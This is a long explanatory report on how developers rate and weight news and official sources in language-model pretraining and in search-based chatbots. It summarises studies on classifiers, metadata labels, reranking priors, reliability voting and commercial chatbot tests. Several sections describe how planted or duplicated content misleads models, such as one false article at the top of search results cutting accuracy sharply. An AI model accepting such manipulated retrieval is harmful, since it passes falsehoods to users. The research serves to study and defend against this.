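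English Wikipedia's editors later deprecated Grokipedia as a source. They were judging a competitor, but they have a good reason unrelated to its politics. If Wikipedia cited an article that Grokipedia had copied from Wikipedia, it would be using its own text as evidence.

AI systems have cited Grokipedia nonetheless. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, including some about Iranian institutions. The model did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked about several subjects on which the encyclopedia was already notorious. This was a small test with selected questions, so it doesn't show how often users see such citations. But it suggests that a new encyclopedia can gain authority quickly on obscure subjects, where a search system finds few alternatives and users are less likely to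 notice errors.

### The federal order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these rules and didn't fix the problem, the developer must pay for removing the model.

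The order doesn't mention source ratings or forbid developers from favouring some sources over others. The first principle arguably supports such preferences, since a model can hardly be truthful if it trusts every website equally. But the second principle could be applied to a rating that an official considers partisan. If agencies defined ideology as broadly as the FTC did in the Omnicom case, they could object to almost any rating of news outlets, including one based on a careful count of errors.

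The order lets developers show compliance by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model and test results, without necessarily revealing the model's internal parameters. A developer that weights sources could keep a record of the errors behind each rating and apply the same threshold to outlets on both sides. That would be a much better defence than pointing to someone else's list, especially if the developer couldn't explain how the list's compilers reached their judgements.

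The procurement rules apply only to models that the government buys, but developers may not want to maintain separate versions for other customers. The FTC has also proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI systems in general, and took public comments until the end of July 2026. *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the policy would let the agency punish companies for answers it dislikes politically. Masnick is a fierce critic of Ferguson, and the FTC presents the policy as consumer protection. But if the FTC adopts it, officials who treated judgements about the accuracy of news as political viewpoints would decide whether an AI system's answers are accurate.

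## Revising source weights in pretraining

Even a good source rating has no effect on a language model until a developer uses it. During pretraining, developers can use ratings to decide which pages to keep, how often to repeat them, and whether to tell the model where each page came from.

### LLaMA and the pages Wikipedia cited

Wikipedia editors' choices of sources had a fairly direct effect on the training data for LLaMA, an influential model that Meta released in February 2023. Meta took 67% of the training text from five Common Crawl snapshots, dating from 2017 to 2020. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they filtered this text by training a simple classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen web pages, then discarding every page that the classifier did not label as a reference. The filter could keep a page that Wikipedia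 did not cite if its text resembled that of cited pages.

Meta published few details of the classifier, so a team building an open copy of LLaMA's training data had to design its own. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that the team extracted 38 million web addresses from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier that uses single words as features. Dropping every page that scored below 0.25 left about as much text as Meta had used.

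When Wikipedia's editors deprecate a source and remove its citations, its pages disappear from the classifier's good examples, but losing one source would hardly change which words the classifier favoured. Even if editors had kept all of the roughly 12,000 links to the *Daily Mail*, these would have made up only 0.03% of the 38 million addresses, or about 95 pages in a sample of 300,000. Without those pages, the classifier would still score the *Mail*'s articles by the same words as any other newspaper's. A classifier like this can learn that editors cite journals and broadsheets more than shops and fan sites, but not that they have stopped trusting one paper.

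Wikipedia's own articles had a more direct influence. They made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training mixture, and LLaMA was trained on them about two and a half times, compared with about once for the Common Crawl text. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) tested how well LLaMA recalled facts in different languages. LLaMA did better in languages whose Wikipedia articles mentioned more of the subjects in the test, with a correlation of 0.78. Meta had removed non-English pages from the Common Crawl text, so Wikipedia was probably LLaMA's main source in most other languages. That makes it more likely that the quality of the articles caused the difference, though languages with good Wikipedias may also be easier for a model in other ways.

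### What current filters reward

Newer filters don't rely on Wikipedia's citations. FineWeb-Edu's selects educational pages, and DataComp-LM's favours pages that resemble a reference set of mostly chatbot conversations. Wettig and colleagues studied how such filters change a corpus as a whole. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

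Both filters changed the mix of pages considerably. They raised the shares of politics, health, science and history, and of formats such as academic writing and question-and-answer forums, though by different amounts. The DataComp-LM filter also kept far more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did. The filters' developers had not set any of these shares.

To measure how much the mix of topics and formats mattered, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mix but picked the pages within each category at random, then trained models on the results. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%, and its mix alone raised it to 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. For the DataComp-LM filter, the mix accounted for only 35% of the gain. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these tests therefore came from favouring certain kinds of page, rather than from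 finding the better pages of each kind. The models had only a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the mix's share of the gain may differ in larger models.

A source's weight therefore depends a lot on what it writes about. The CDC publishes explanatory text about health, so FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably score its vaccine page highly both before and after November 2025. A newspaper that replaced council reports with celebrity gossip might lose weight because of its subjects rather than its errors. A site that gave up reporting to publish cheaply produced how-to articles could even gain weight.

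Developers also choose mixtures by how well the resulting models do on tests, and the best mixture depends on the test. In the same study, the best mixture for MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, had much more text on science and technology. The best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had more tutorials and more text on hobbies and fashion. Neither test is designed to measure whether a model repeats a particular outlet's errors, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss a source's decline.

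A filter for well-written text misses well-written falsehoods because it scores only the text itself. The DataComp-LM filter scores words and pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing "no" with "an" in the sentence "The trial followed 3,000 children and found no increase in seizures" would barely change the score, although at most one of the two versions is true. Checking them requires the trial's results, which the filter doesn't have.

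A large language model could do better as a grader, because it can compare a page with what it learned in training. Wettig and colleagues mention earlier work that had models rate pages for factual accuracy. This should catch errors about well-documented subjects. But the grader's training data would cover little about recent events, and it might mark down a true report that contradicted that older data. It might also be swayed by style and give a high rating to a hoax written in sober prose. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language.

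### Telling the model where text came from

Developers usually leave out each page's web address during pretraining, so the model must often rely on the wording alone to tell a careful report from a hoax. They could instead put a label naming the source before each document.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with biographies of invented people, which let them calculate how much information a model had stored. One eighth of the training text counted as useful because each fact in it appeared 100 times. The rest was junk about another 100 million people, who appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. Adding the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special marker before every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of 2, even though the model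 had no other sign of which biographies were useful.

However, the "useful" text in this experiment was text whose facts were repeated often enough for a model to learn them. Every biography was fictional, and the junk was useless only because its facts came up too rarely. A propaganda site that told the same false story in hundreds of versions would resemble the useful text more than the junk, so a model might learn its claims especially well. A source label helps a model tell sources apart, but it doesn't show which ones are accurate.

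Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens this way. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The final stage without labels was essential, because a model trained with domain labels throughout scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

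When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, the model still scored 56.7%, so this gain apparently came from the grouping of pages by site rather than from the site names. This could be useful when a source declines, because a developer can decide how to group the pages. For example, CNET's three periods could have three different labels, so that the model would not treat articles from 2015 and 2023 as coming from the same source.

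Labels can also change how a finished model behaves. Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before a set of common-sense questions, and the model's score rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of the forum 4chan, the score was 53.6%. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic text less likely. If a newspaper declined after a model had learned dated labels, a developer could try using labels from the newspaper's better years to steer the model without retraining it.

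This works only if the developer attached the right labels before training. The safest labels are probably the web address and publication date, because they stay correct when the source's rating changes. Some earlier researchers put quality scores before training text, but a score records the developer's opinion at the time of training. If someone later showed that the source had already been declining for two years by then, the model would have learned from hundreds or thousands of misleading labels.

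None of these experiments tested whether a label stops a false claim from appearing in answers to ordinary questions, which people don't usually begin with a web address. A model might learn a false claim from pages labeled "cnet.com, 2023" and then repeat it to anyone who asked about the subject.

Researchers could test this cheaply with small models. They could plant invented claims in text from a source's bad period, train one model with dated labels and another without, and ask both models plain questions about the claims. They should plant some true claims there too, because otherwise a model that had learned less from those years overall would seem to have become better at rejecting false claims. Until someone runs such a test, it remains unproven that labels can correct for a source's decline, though they are a promising way to record where text came from. Gao and colleagues also ran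 each of their experiments only once, on English text, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

### What models learn about outlets

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 websites from 0 to 1, giving them only the web addresses. They compared the answers with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

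All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ranking, but 0.79 with each other's, probably because the companies train their models on much of the same web text. A developer who asked several models to rate sources for the next training corpus would therefore get much less independent information than the number of models suggests, and all of it would come from old text.

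Five of the nine models also mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones tended to make more errors. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably know more sites, though Yang and Menczer did not find that larger models were consistently more accurate or less biased.

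Yang and Menczer measured political lean by subtracting each site's expert rating from the model's rating, using 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one US party. By this measure, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. Telling a model to answer as a Republican made it favour right-leaning sites instead, and telling it to answer as an independent brought its ratings closer to the experts'. The subtraction is a good way to allow for real differences in accuracy, but it relies on the experts' ratings being fair. If they were too generous to left-leaning sites, the models' lean is larger than measured, and if they were too harsh, it is smaller.

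How a developer could change these preferences depends on where they come from. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise what other texts say about an outlet. Khan and colleagues have some evidence that fits this explanation. They counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora, and the counts did not explain the models' preferences. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. What people write about an outlet probably matters more than how often they mention it.

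If a model learns how much to trust a source partly from what other texts say about it, a developer who removed a declining newspaper's articles from the corpus would leave much of its reputation in place. Decades of textbooks, obituaries and prize announcements would still describe it as a great newspaper. A reformed tabloid could likewise keep its bad reputation, because accounts of its old scandals would stay in the corpus however carefully it now checked its facts.

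Models seem able to learn that a source is good only on some subjects. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models preferred a paper labeled *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. This resembles a topic-limited rating, though nobody designed it. The effect was weaker for news outlets, so a model might not confine its doubts about Fox News to politics the way Wikipedia's editors do.

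An outlet's name can affect a model's judgment of an article more than the evidence in it. Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each test article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. In the image-reading model they studied most closely, changing the outlet's name affected the credibility judgment about 1.8 times as much as changing the sourcing. The model still judged poorly sourced articles from reputable outlets credible, at average odds of about 5 to 1, but did not judge well-sourced articles from tabloids credible.

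The same model could tell good sourcing from bad when asked directly, but gave sourcing too little weight when judging credibility. Across seven models, the ratio ranged from about 0.4 to 3.4, so this is not a fixed property of language models. Where the ratio is high, a respected newspaper in decline would keep much of its credibility with the model, even if its new articles were visibly worse.

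Liao and Cao reduced the effect by 89% with a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet. This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who found that telling models not to favour any source made little difference. The tasks were different, but the wording may also matter, because Liao and Cao told the model what to use instead. Khan and colleagues found that models followed such concrete instructions quite well. When told to prioritise price, a small OpenAI model chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

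Changing the model's internal activity directly was less effective. Liao and Cao found a pattern of activity that represented an outlet's credibility, and weakening it cut the effect by 41%. This also worked on seven outlets they had not used to find the pattern. But it changed trust in outlets generally, so a developer could not use it to lower a model's trust in one newspaper alone.

### Remove, sample less, label or correct later

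A developer who learns that a source has declined could remove its text from the next corpus, include less of it, label it, or correct the model in later training. The first two options are the simplest, and how well they work depends mainly on whether the developer has dates for the text.

A hypothetical outlet has published 100 million tokens of text: 60 million while it was reliable, 20 million during an uncertain period, and 20 million after a clear decline. These periods roughly resemble CNET's three. The table shows how many tokens, in millions, would remain under different weights.

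| Treatment | Reliable period | Uncertain period | After the decline | Total | Share from after the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| One weight of 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 2 | 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove only the last period | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

The single weight and the dated weights keep the same 2 million tokens from the bad period, but the single weight also discards 54 million tokens of sound reporting, and a fifth of what remains still comes from after the decline. A single weight makes sense only when dates are missing or the source could have altered its old pages, as archive.today's operator could. The numbers 0.5 and 0.1 are only illustrations, and a developer would need evidence about each period to set them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*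 (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) scores an outlet's dated articles and counts recent ones more, and a similar method might provide that evidence.

The outlet's 100 million tokens would be 0.01% of a trillion-token corpus, so none of these choices would noticeably change a model's general ability. The choices matter most for subjects that few other sources cover. If the outlet were a town's only newspaper, the 54 million tokens might contain nearly everything a model could learn about the town's past.

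Lowering a source's weight reduces how often the model sees a false claim, but it rarely keeps the claim out altogether. With a weight of 0.1, each article has a one in ten chance of entering the corpus. If the outlet repeated a false claim in 50 articles, about five would get in, and the chance that none would is only about 0.5%. A tenfold cut in exposure would also reduce what the model learns by less than a factor of ten. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments without junk data, models that saw each fact 100 times could still store about half as much as models that saw each one 1,000 times. Lower weights therefore suit sources that are careless but mostly right, while fabricated text, such as paper mill output, is better removed.

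Weights at different stages can also cancel each other. If Olmo 3's developers had given a fluent but unreliable source a weight of 0.1, their sevenfold repetition of high-scoring pages could have raised its best-written articles to 0.7. A developer can prevent this by limiting how often each page from a downgraded source appears. Developers also tend to build a corpus of a fixed size, so other pages replace whatever they remove. If those pages come from worse sites on the same subject, the corpus could become less accurate.

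Copies on other sites are a bigger problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl as a collection of more than 300 billion pages, full of duplicates, that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. News sites republish each other's stories, and spam sites steal them. A rule that removes everything from one web address misses those copies. Developers usually delete duplicates, but the copy they keep may come from another site, with nothing to connect it to the source they meant to downgrade.

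To avoid this, a developer could group identical and nearly identical pages before deleting any, find out which outlet published the text first, and apply that outlet's rating to the whole group. This would also protect reliable text. An old CNET article that survives only on another site, for example, could keep the good rating CNET had when the article was published. The method would still miss rewritten versions. When a false story has spread widely, most versions in the training data may be other outlets' rewrites, so downgrading the original source would achieve little.

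Rating only the largest sites would still cover much of a corpus. In the web text that Gao and colleagues used, the top 0.2% of domains supplied 42% of the text, and the top 2% supplied 65%. Training a model costs more than rating sites. Touvron and colleagues used 2,048 graphics processors for about 21 days to train the biggest LLaMA model, or about a million processor-hours. No developer would retrain a model just because one newspaper had declined, so developers normally apply a new weight when they train the next model.

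A model can come out long after its training data was collected. LLaMA's newest Common Crawl pages were from 2020, so they were at least two years old when it was released. This delay partly limits the harm from a source's decline, since a model can't learn false claims from articles published after its developer collected the data. But the model also keeps whatever trust in the source it has learned, and if it can search the web, it may apply that trust to the source's new articles.

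Later training can change this trust sooner and at much lower cost. A developer could train the model on examples in which it checks a declined source's recent claims against other evidence but still accepts the source's older work. Khan and colleagues compared two models with the same pretraining, and their results suggest that later training can change source preferences considerably. Later training is much less reliable for removing what a model has already learned from a source, as Paul and colleagues found with the claims of retracted papers.

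Later training could also reduce a model's trust too broadly. After hundreds of examples in which a newspaper's recent claims turn out to be wrong, the model might also put less trust in the paper's old articles, or in similar newspapers that haven't changed. The developer should therefore test the model on articles that were not in the training examples, including some from the paper's reliable years and some from comparable outlets. If its trust in those falls too, the training has reduced its trust in newspapers in general.

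## Revising source weights in retrieval

A developer can't easily remove a newspaper's articles from a finished model, but a chatbot that searches the web fetches its sources for each question. If the search system keeps its source weights in a table, the developer can change a weight there and the next answer will use it. Retraining a model can take weeks, whereas this change can take effect within a day, most of which would be spent on testing.

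Companies already repair search-based answers quickly. According to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the US public broadcaster NPR, Microsoft's Bing search engine stopped showing AI summaries for questions it had failed in NPR's test, and Google had updated some of its answers. These repairs seem to have covered only particular questions, whereas lowering the weight of a source that published a false story would also give some protection against its next one.

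### When a fetched page contradicts the model

Giving a source a new weight changes which pages a model reads but not what it learned in training, and the two may conflict. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested four models on 12 health claims. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, read a counterclaim it had written to contradict its answer, and rated the claim again. The researchers varied the counterclaim's supposed source in four steps, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also varied the evidence behind it in four steps, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

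The models changed their ratings least on clearly false claims and more on claims that exaggerated a real effect. In most models, the largest changes were on reasonable claims stated too absolutely. The researchers divided each change by a measure of how strong the source and evidence were, so a model that moved one point in all 16 combinations would average about 0.27. Converted back to points, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, moved about a tenth of a point on clearly false claims. Llama 3.3 moved about one point on these, too much to fit the paper's description of "immunity", and more than two and a half points on the absolute claims.

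A page stating flatly that vaccines cause autism would probably count as a clearly false claim. The CDC's new page instead says that the evidence doesn't justify stating firmly that vaccines don't cause autism, and models may resist that less. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source was enough by itself to move the models further. A captured agency's page could therefore still influence a model that reads it, even if the page ranks low in the search results.

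### A reliability prior in the ranking

Most systems that fetch documents for a model start by measuring similarity, a number for how closely a document's content matches the question. A misleading post about vaccines can match as well as a medical study. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple correction, which multiplies the similarity by a reliability prior, a number set in advance for each type of source:

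score = similarity × prior

One retrieval system assigned a prior of 0.95 to peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 to government pages, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to organisation reports, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to user posts, 0.35 to unknown sources and 0.30 to AI-generated text. It fetched the 15 documents most similar to the query, multiplied each document's similarity by its source's prior, and kept the five with the highest scores.

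The researchers tested this on 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones they had written to match the test questions closely. They looked at the top five results for each of ten questions, 50 results in all. The number of relevant results rose from 24 to 36, while the number of misleading ones fell only from 16 to 14 and rose for two of the questions.

"Relevant" here meant that a document was on the right topic, so the larger improvement doesn't show that the documents were more accurate. The drop in misleading documents tests accuracy more directly, and it was surprisingly small given how heavily the priors penalised them. A misleading user post with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.36, and a peer-reviewed paper would need a similarity of only 0.38 to outrank it. The posts could stay in the top five only if few of the 15 candidates came from better sources. Priors only reorder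 the documents that the search finds, so they can't make up for good documents missing from the collection.

An optional step raised each document's prior based on the priors of its three most similar neighbours. It had little effect in the test, but it would be risky in a real system because it can only raise priors. If an AI-generated page imitated three peer-reviewed papers, with a similarity of 0.8 to each, its prior would rise from 0.30 to about 0.53.

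The researchers also tried adjusting the priors after each question, using their own answer key. A source type gained 0.015 when it was one they expected to be relevant and lost 0.025 for a misleading document. After ten questions, the prior for government pages had risen from 0.90 to 0.995. This is the wrong direction for an agency in decline, and the rise is weak evidence of accuracy because the rule rewarded government pages for being the expected type. All ten misleading documents were AI-generated or user-written, but the priors for those types did not change. The run therefore seems to have included none of them, and it did not test whether feedback can lower a prior that is too high.

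Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also acknowledge that they chose the priors by judgement, that ten questions are too few to test for statistical significance, and that the system had each document's true source type. When they labelled misleading documents as coming from better sources, the priors were worse at keeping those documents out.

Such mislabelling also happens outside experiments. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots confusing established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them. Developers should therefore attach weights to verified web addresses, never to the name or logo on a page.

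### Ranking a changed official page

With these priors, a government page that had become unreliable would still rank too high. Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the search finds a changed official page with a similarity to the question of 0.80 and a medical society's page with 0.85. The official page scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The society's page counts as an organisation report and scores 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, so it ranks lower despite matching the question better. With the prior of 0.995 from the feedback step, the official page would score about 0.80.

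The developer could reverse the order by cutting the prior for all government sources to 0.50. The table shows how this would affect two other pages and compares it with setting a prior of 0.30 for the changed page alone.

| Page | Similarity | Original priors | All government at 0.50 | Changed page alone at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed official page | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Medical society | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
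| Another country's health agency | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Blog | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The general cut ranks the medical society first, but it also ranks a reliable foreign health agency below a blog. It would do the same to weather services, statistics offices and the CDC's own flu data, none of which were involved in the change.

Each weight therefore has to apply to a specific combination of source, topic and date. For example, the CDC's statements about vaccines and autism published since 19 November 2025 could get a low prior, while its other statements kept their existing prior. The search system would look first for a rating that matches the source, topic and date, then for a general rating of the source, and finally for the prior for that type of source. Wikipedia also limits ratings by date and topic, and this scheme would let software apply those limits.

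Like those ratings, the rule is weak on pages that cover mixed subjects or have misleading dates. Retrieval adds another problem, because a search index may hold only the current version of a page. The developer then has to add an archived copy so that the system can retrieve the better text.

Any prior below about 0.74 would rank the medical society above the changed page, but that may not be enough either, because a model given the top five documents would probably still receive both. The developer could exclude the changed page, but a user who asks what the CDC now recommends needs to see it. A better option is to give the model the page along with the date of the change and a short note that the agency's scientists had no part in it.

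### Estimating reliability from agreement

Someone has to choose all these priors, which takes work and invites disputes. Researchers have tried to avoid this by estimating a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that does this in four steps:

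1. It puts a set of factual questions to each source separately. A language model answers from that source's documents alone, or answers "I don't know".
2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights.
3. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. The system recalculates the weights from these figures and holds the vote again, repeating this until the weights settle.

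A source's weight is its estimated reliability multiplied by the number of sources, minus one, so one reliable source can outvote several poor ones. In one example with six sources, two dated the return of a television series to November 2018. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32, giving that date a combined weight of about 1.5. Another source, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave the correct date, November 2017, which won with a weight of 4.3. The other three gave no date.

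Hwang and colleagues also tested nine simulated sources that were right either 90% or 10% of the time. When more than four were unreliable, simple majority voting did much worse, but RA-RAG still did well. The unreliable sources may have been easy to overcome, however, because sources that err independently tend to give different wrong answers.

They then estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175 for one politician (the true figure was 0.165), 0.539 for another (0.606), and 0.660 for an account that posts breaking news (0.738). These are good estimates, but the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, and the news search could have returned articles about PolitiFact's verdicts. The news account is a harder test because less had been published about its recent posts. The system judged about 80% of those posts correctly.

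A general estimate can also hide a decline on one subject. If an agency that answered 190 of 200 questions correctly starts getting five more wrong, all about vaccines, its reliability drops only from 95% to 92.5%. To notice the change, a developer would need to ask many questions about vaccines and use only recent pages. RA-RAG also needs periodic updates, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source could suddenly publish a lot of false material between updates, for example after a hack.

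### When sources copy one another

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their answers separately. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, described this problem long before chatbots, in work on combining conflicting databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

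| Researcher | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 (copies 3) | Source 5 (copies 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A vote among the first three sources is right about four of the five researchers and ties on Carey. Adding the two copies makes the vote wrong about three.

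RA-RAG's method would make this worse. Source 3 matches the winning answer every time, so its estimated reliability would be 100%, although only 40% of its entries are right. Source 1 would get 40%, although all its entries are right. Repeating the vote with these weights gives the same winners, so the method would settle on these estimates.

Shared mistakes are a useful sign of copying. Independent sources often agree on a correct answer because there is only one, but they seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and every question has five possible wrong answers. If they work separately, they will give the same wrong answer to about 0.8% of questions. If one copies 80% of its entries from the other, that share rises to about 16%. Under the model that Dong and colleagues use, each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 20, while a shared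 correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

Using this sign requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the system is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues handle this by repeatedly estimating the true answers, the sources' accuracy and the copying in turn. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that, with just 55 sources and 16,000 facts, looking for copies made the whole process ten to a hundred times slower. Sources may also copy only on some subjects, rewrite what they take, or fail to update it when the original changes.

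*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. If a hundred clinics and school districts copied a health agency's accurate vaccine page, they would look like a hundred separate confirmations of it. If the agency then declined and the page became less accurate, any copies that updated automatically would confirm the new version too, and the agency's estimated reliability would hardly move.

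A government that controls many outlets can produce the same false agreement on purpose. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages and finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur. A system that looked for agreement among Uyghur pages could easily count one government's position many times.

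Language models have a similar weakness even without a formal vote, since repetition alone can reverse their preference for a more credible source. The duplicated text itself seems to cause this. When Schuster and colleagues printed a table of facts only once, with two social media users' names above it, models still preferred a conflicting table from a government agency. A search system could therefore merge near-identical pages into one passage and list every publisher at the top.

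The researchers also trained a small model to resist repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, this cut the effect by almost 80% and kept most of the model's original preferences. It would help against spam but could do harm after a government agency declines, because it protects a ranking that puts government first. It also made the model less responsive when two different users agreed. If a dozen medical societies contradict a changed official page based on their own reviews of the evidence, the model should take that into account.

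A developer can weigh sources more fairly by grouping those that share an owner or an original text and counting each group once. The system should also give more weight to a source that adds evidence, such as a new study, than to one that only repeats a conclusion.

### One false article at the top

Copies help a false claim outnumber the truth, but a model can also accept a false claim when true ones are more common. In their *Synthetic Web* experiments, Shah and Ozgur generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and made 43% of the sites unreliable. They wrote questions about the invented events and dropped any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. Six models then attempted each question ten times with an ordinary search and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results.

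GPT-5's accuracy fell the most in points, from 65.1% to 18.2%. It also fell from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Several articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually appeared in only one. In a small sample from one of the webs, human participants using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

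The models searched barely more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without it and 6.61 with it, although the limit was 100 rounds. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of quality, but they did not test the article at other ranks, so its content may also have mattered.

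If they are right, a small cut in a declined source's weight could be useless, because the source might still rank first. The developer should check how often it ranks first before and after the cut. The developer could also require the system to find a second, independent source before it answers. The experiments used simple instructions that did not ask for this, and commercial products may have better safeguards.

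### Tests of commercial chatbots

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six commercial chatbots with web access and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked each product two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other worded as if it had. They published the results in August.

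The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The search engines failed more often even though they passed if just one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's failed most of the time.

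These results are much better than those from the artificial webs, but the test was also easier in some ways. Nobody had forced a false article to the top of the search results, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story. In separate research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others. A chatbot may do well on a famous falsehood because it finds the correction, and do worse on a new or obscure one.

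In some answers, a chatbot judged where a claim came from. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine, so giving *Le Point* a high weight would have made this error worse.

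Sites aligned with a foreign state appeared more often in Claude's answers when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This fits the idea that bad sources cause bad answers, but a shortage of reliable coverage could also cause both. A developer could test this by removing those sites from the search results and asking the same questions again.

The test was in English, and results may be worse in other languages. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. Other tests have produced worse results even in English. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, an AI evaluation company, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice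 of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. That figure is more useful here because people disagree much more about bias.

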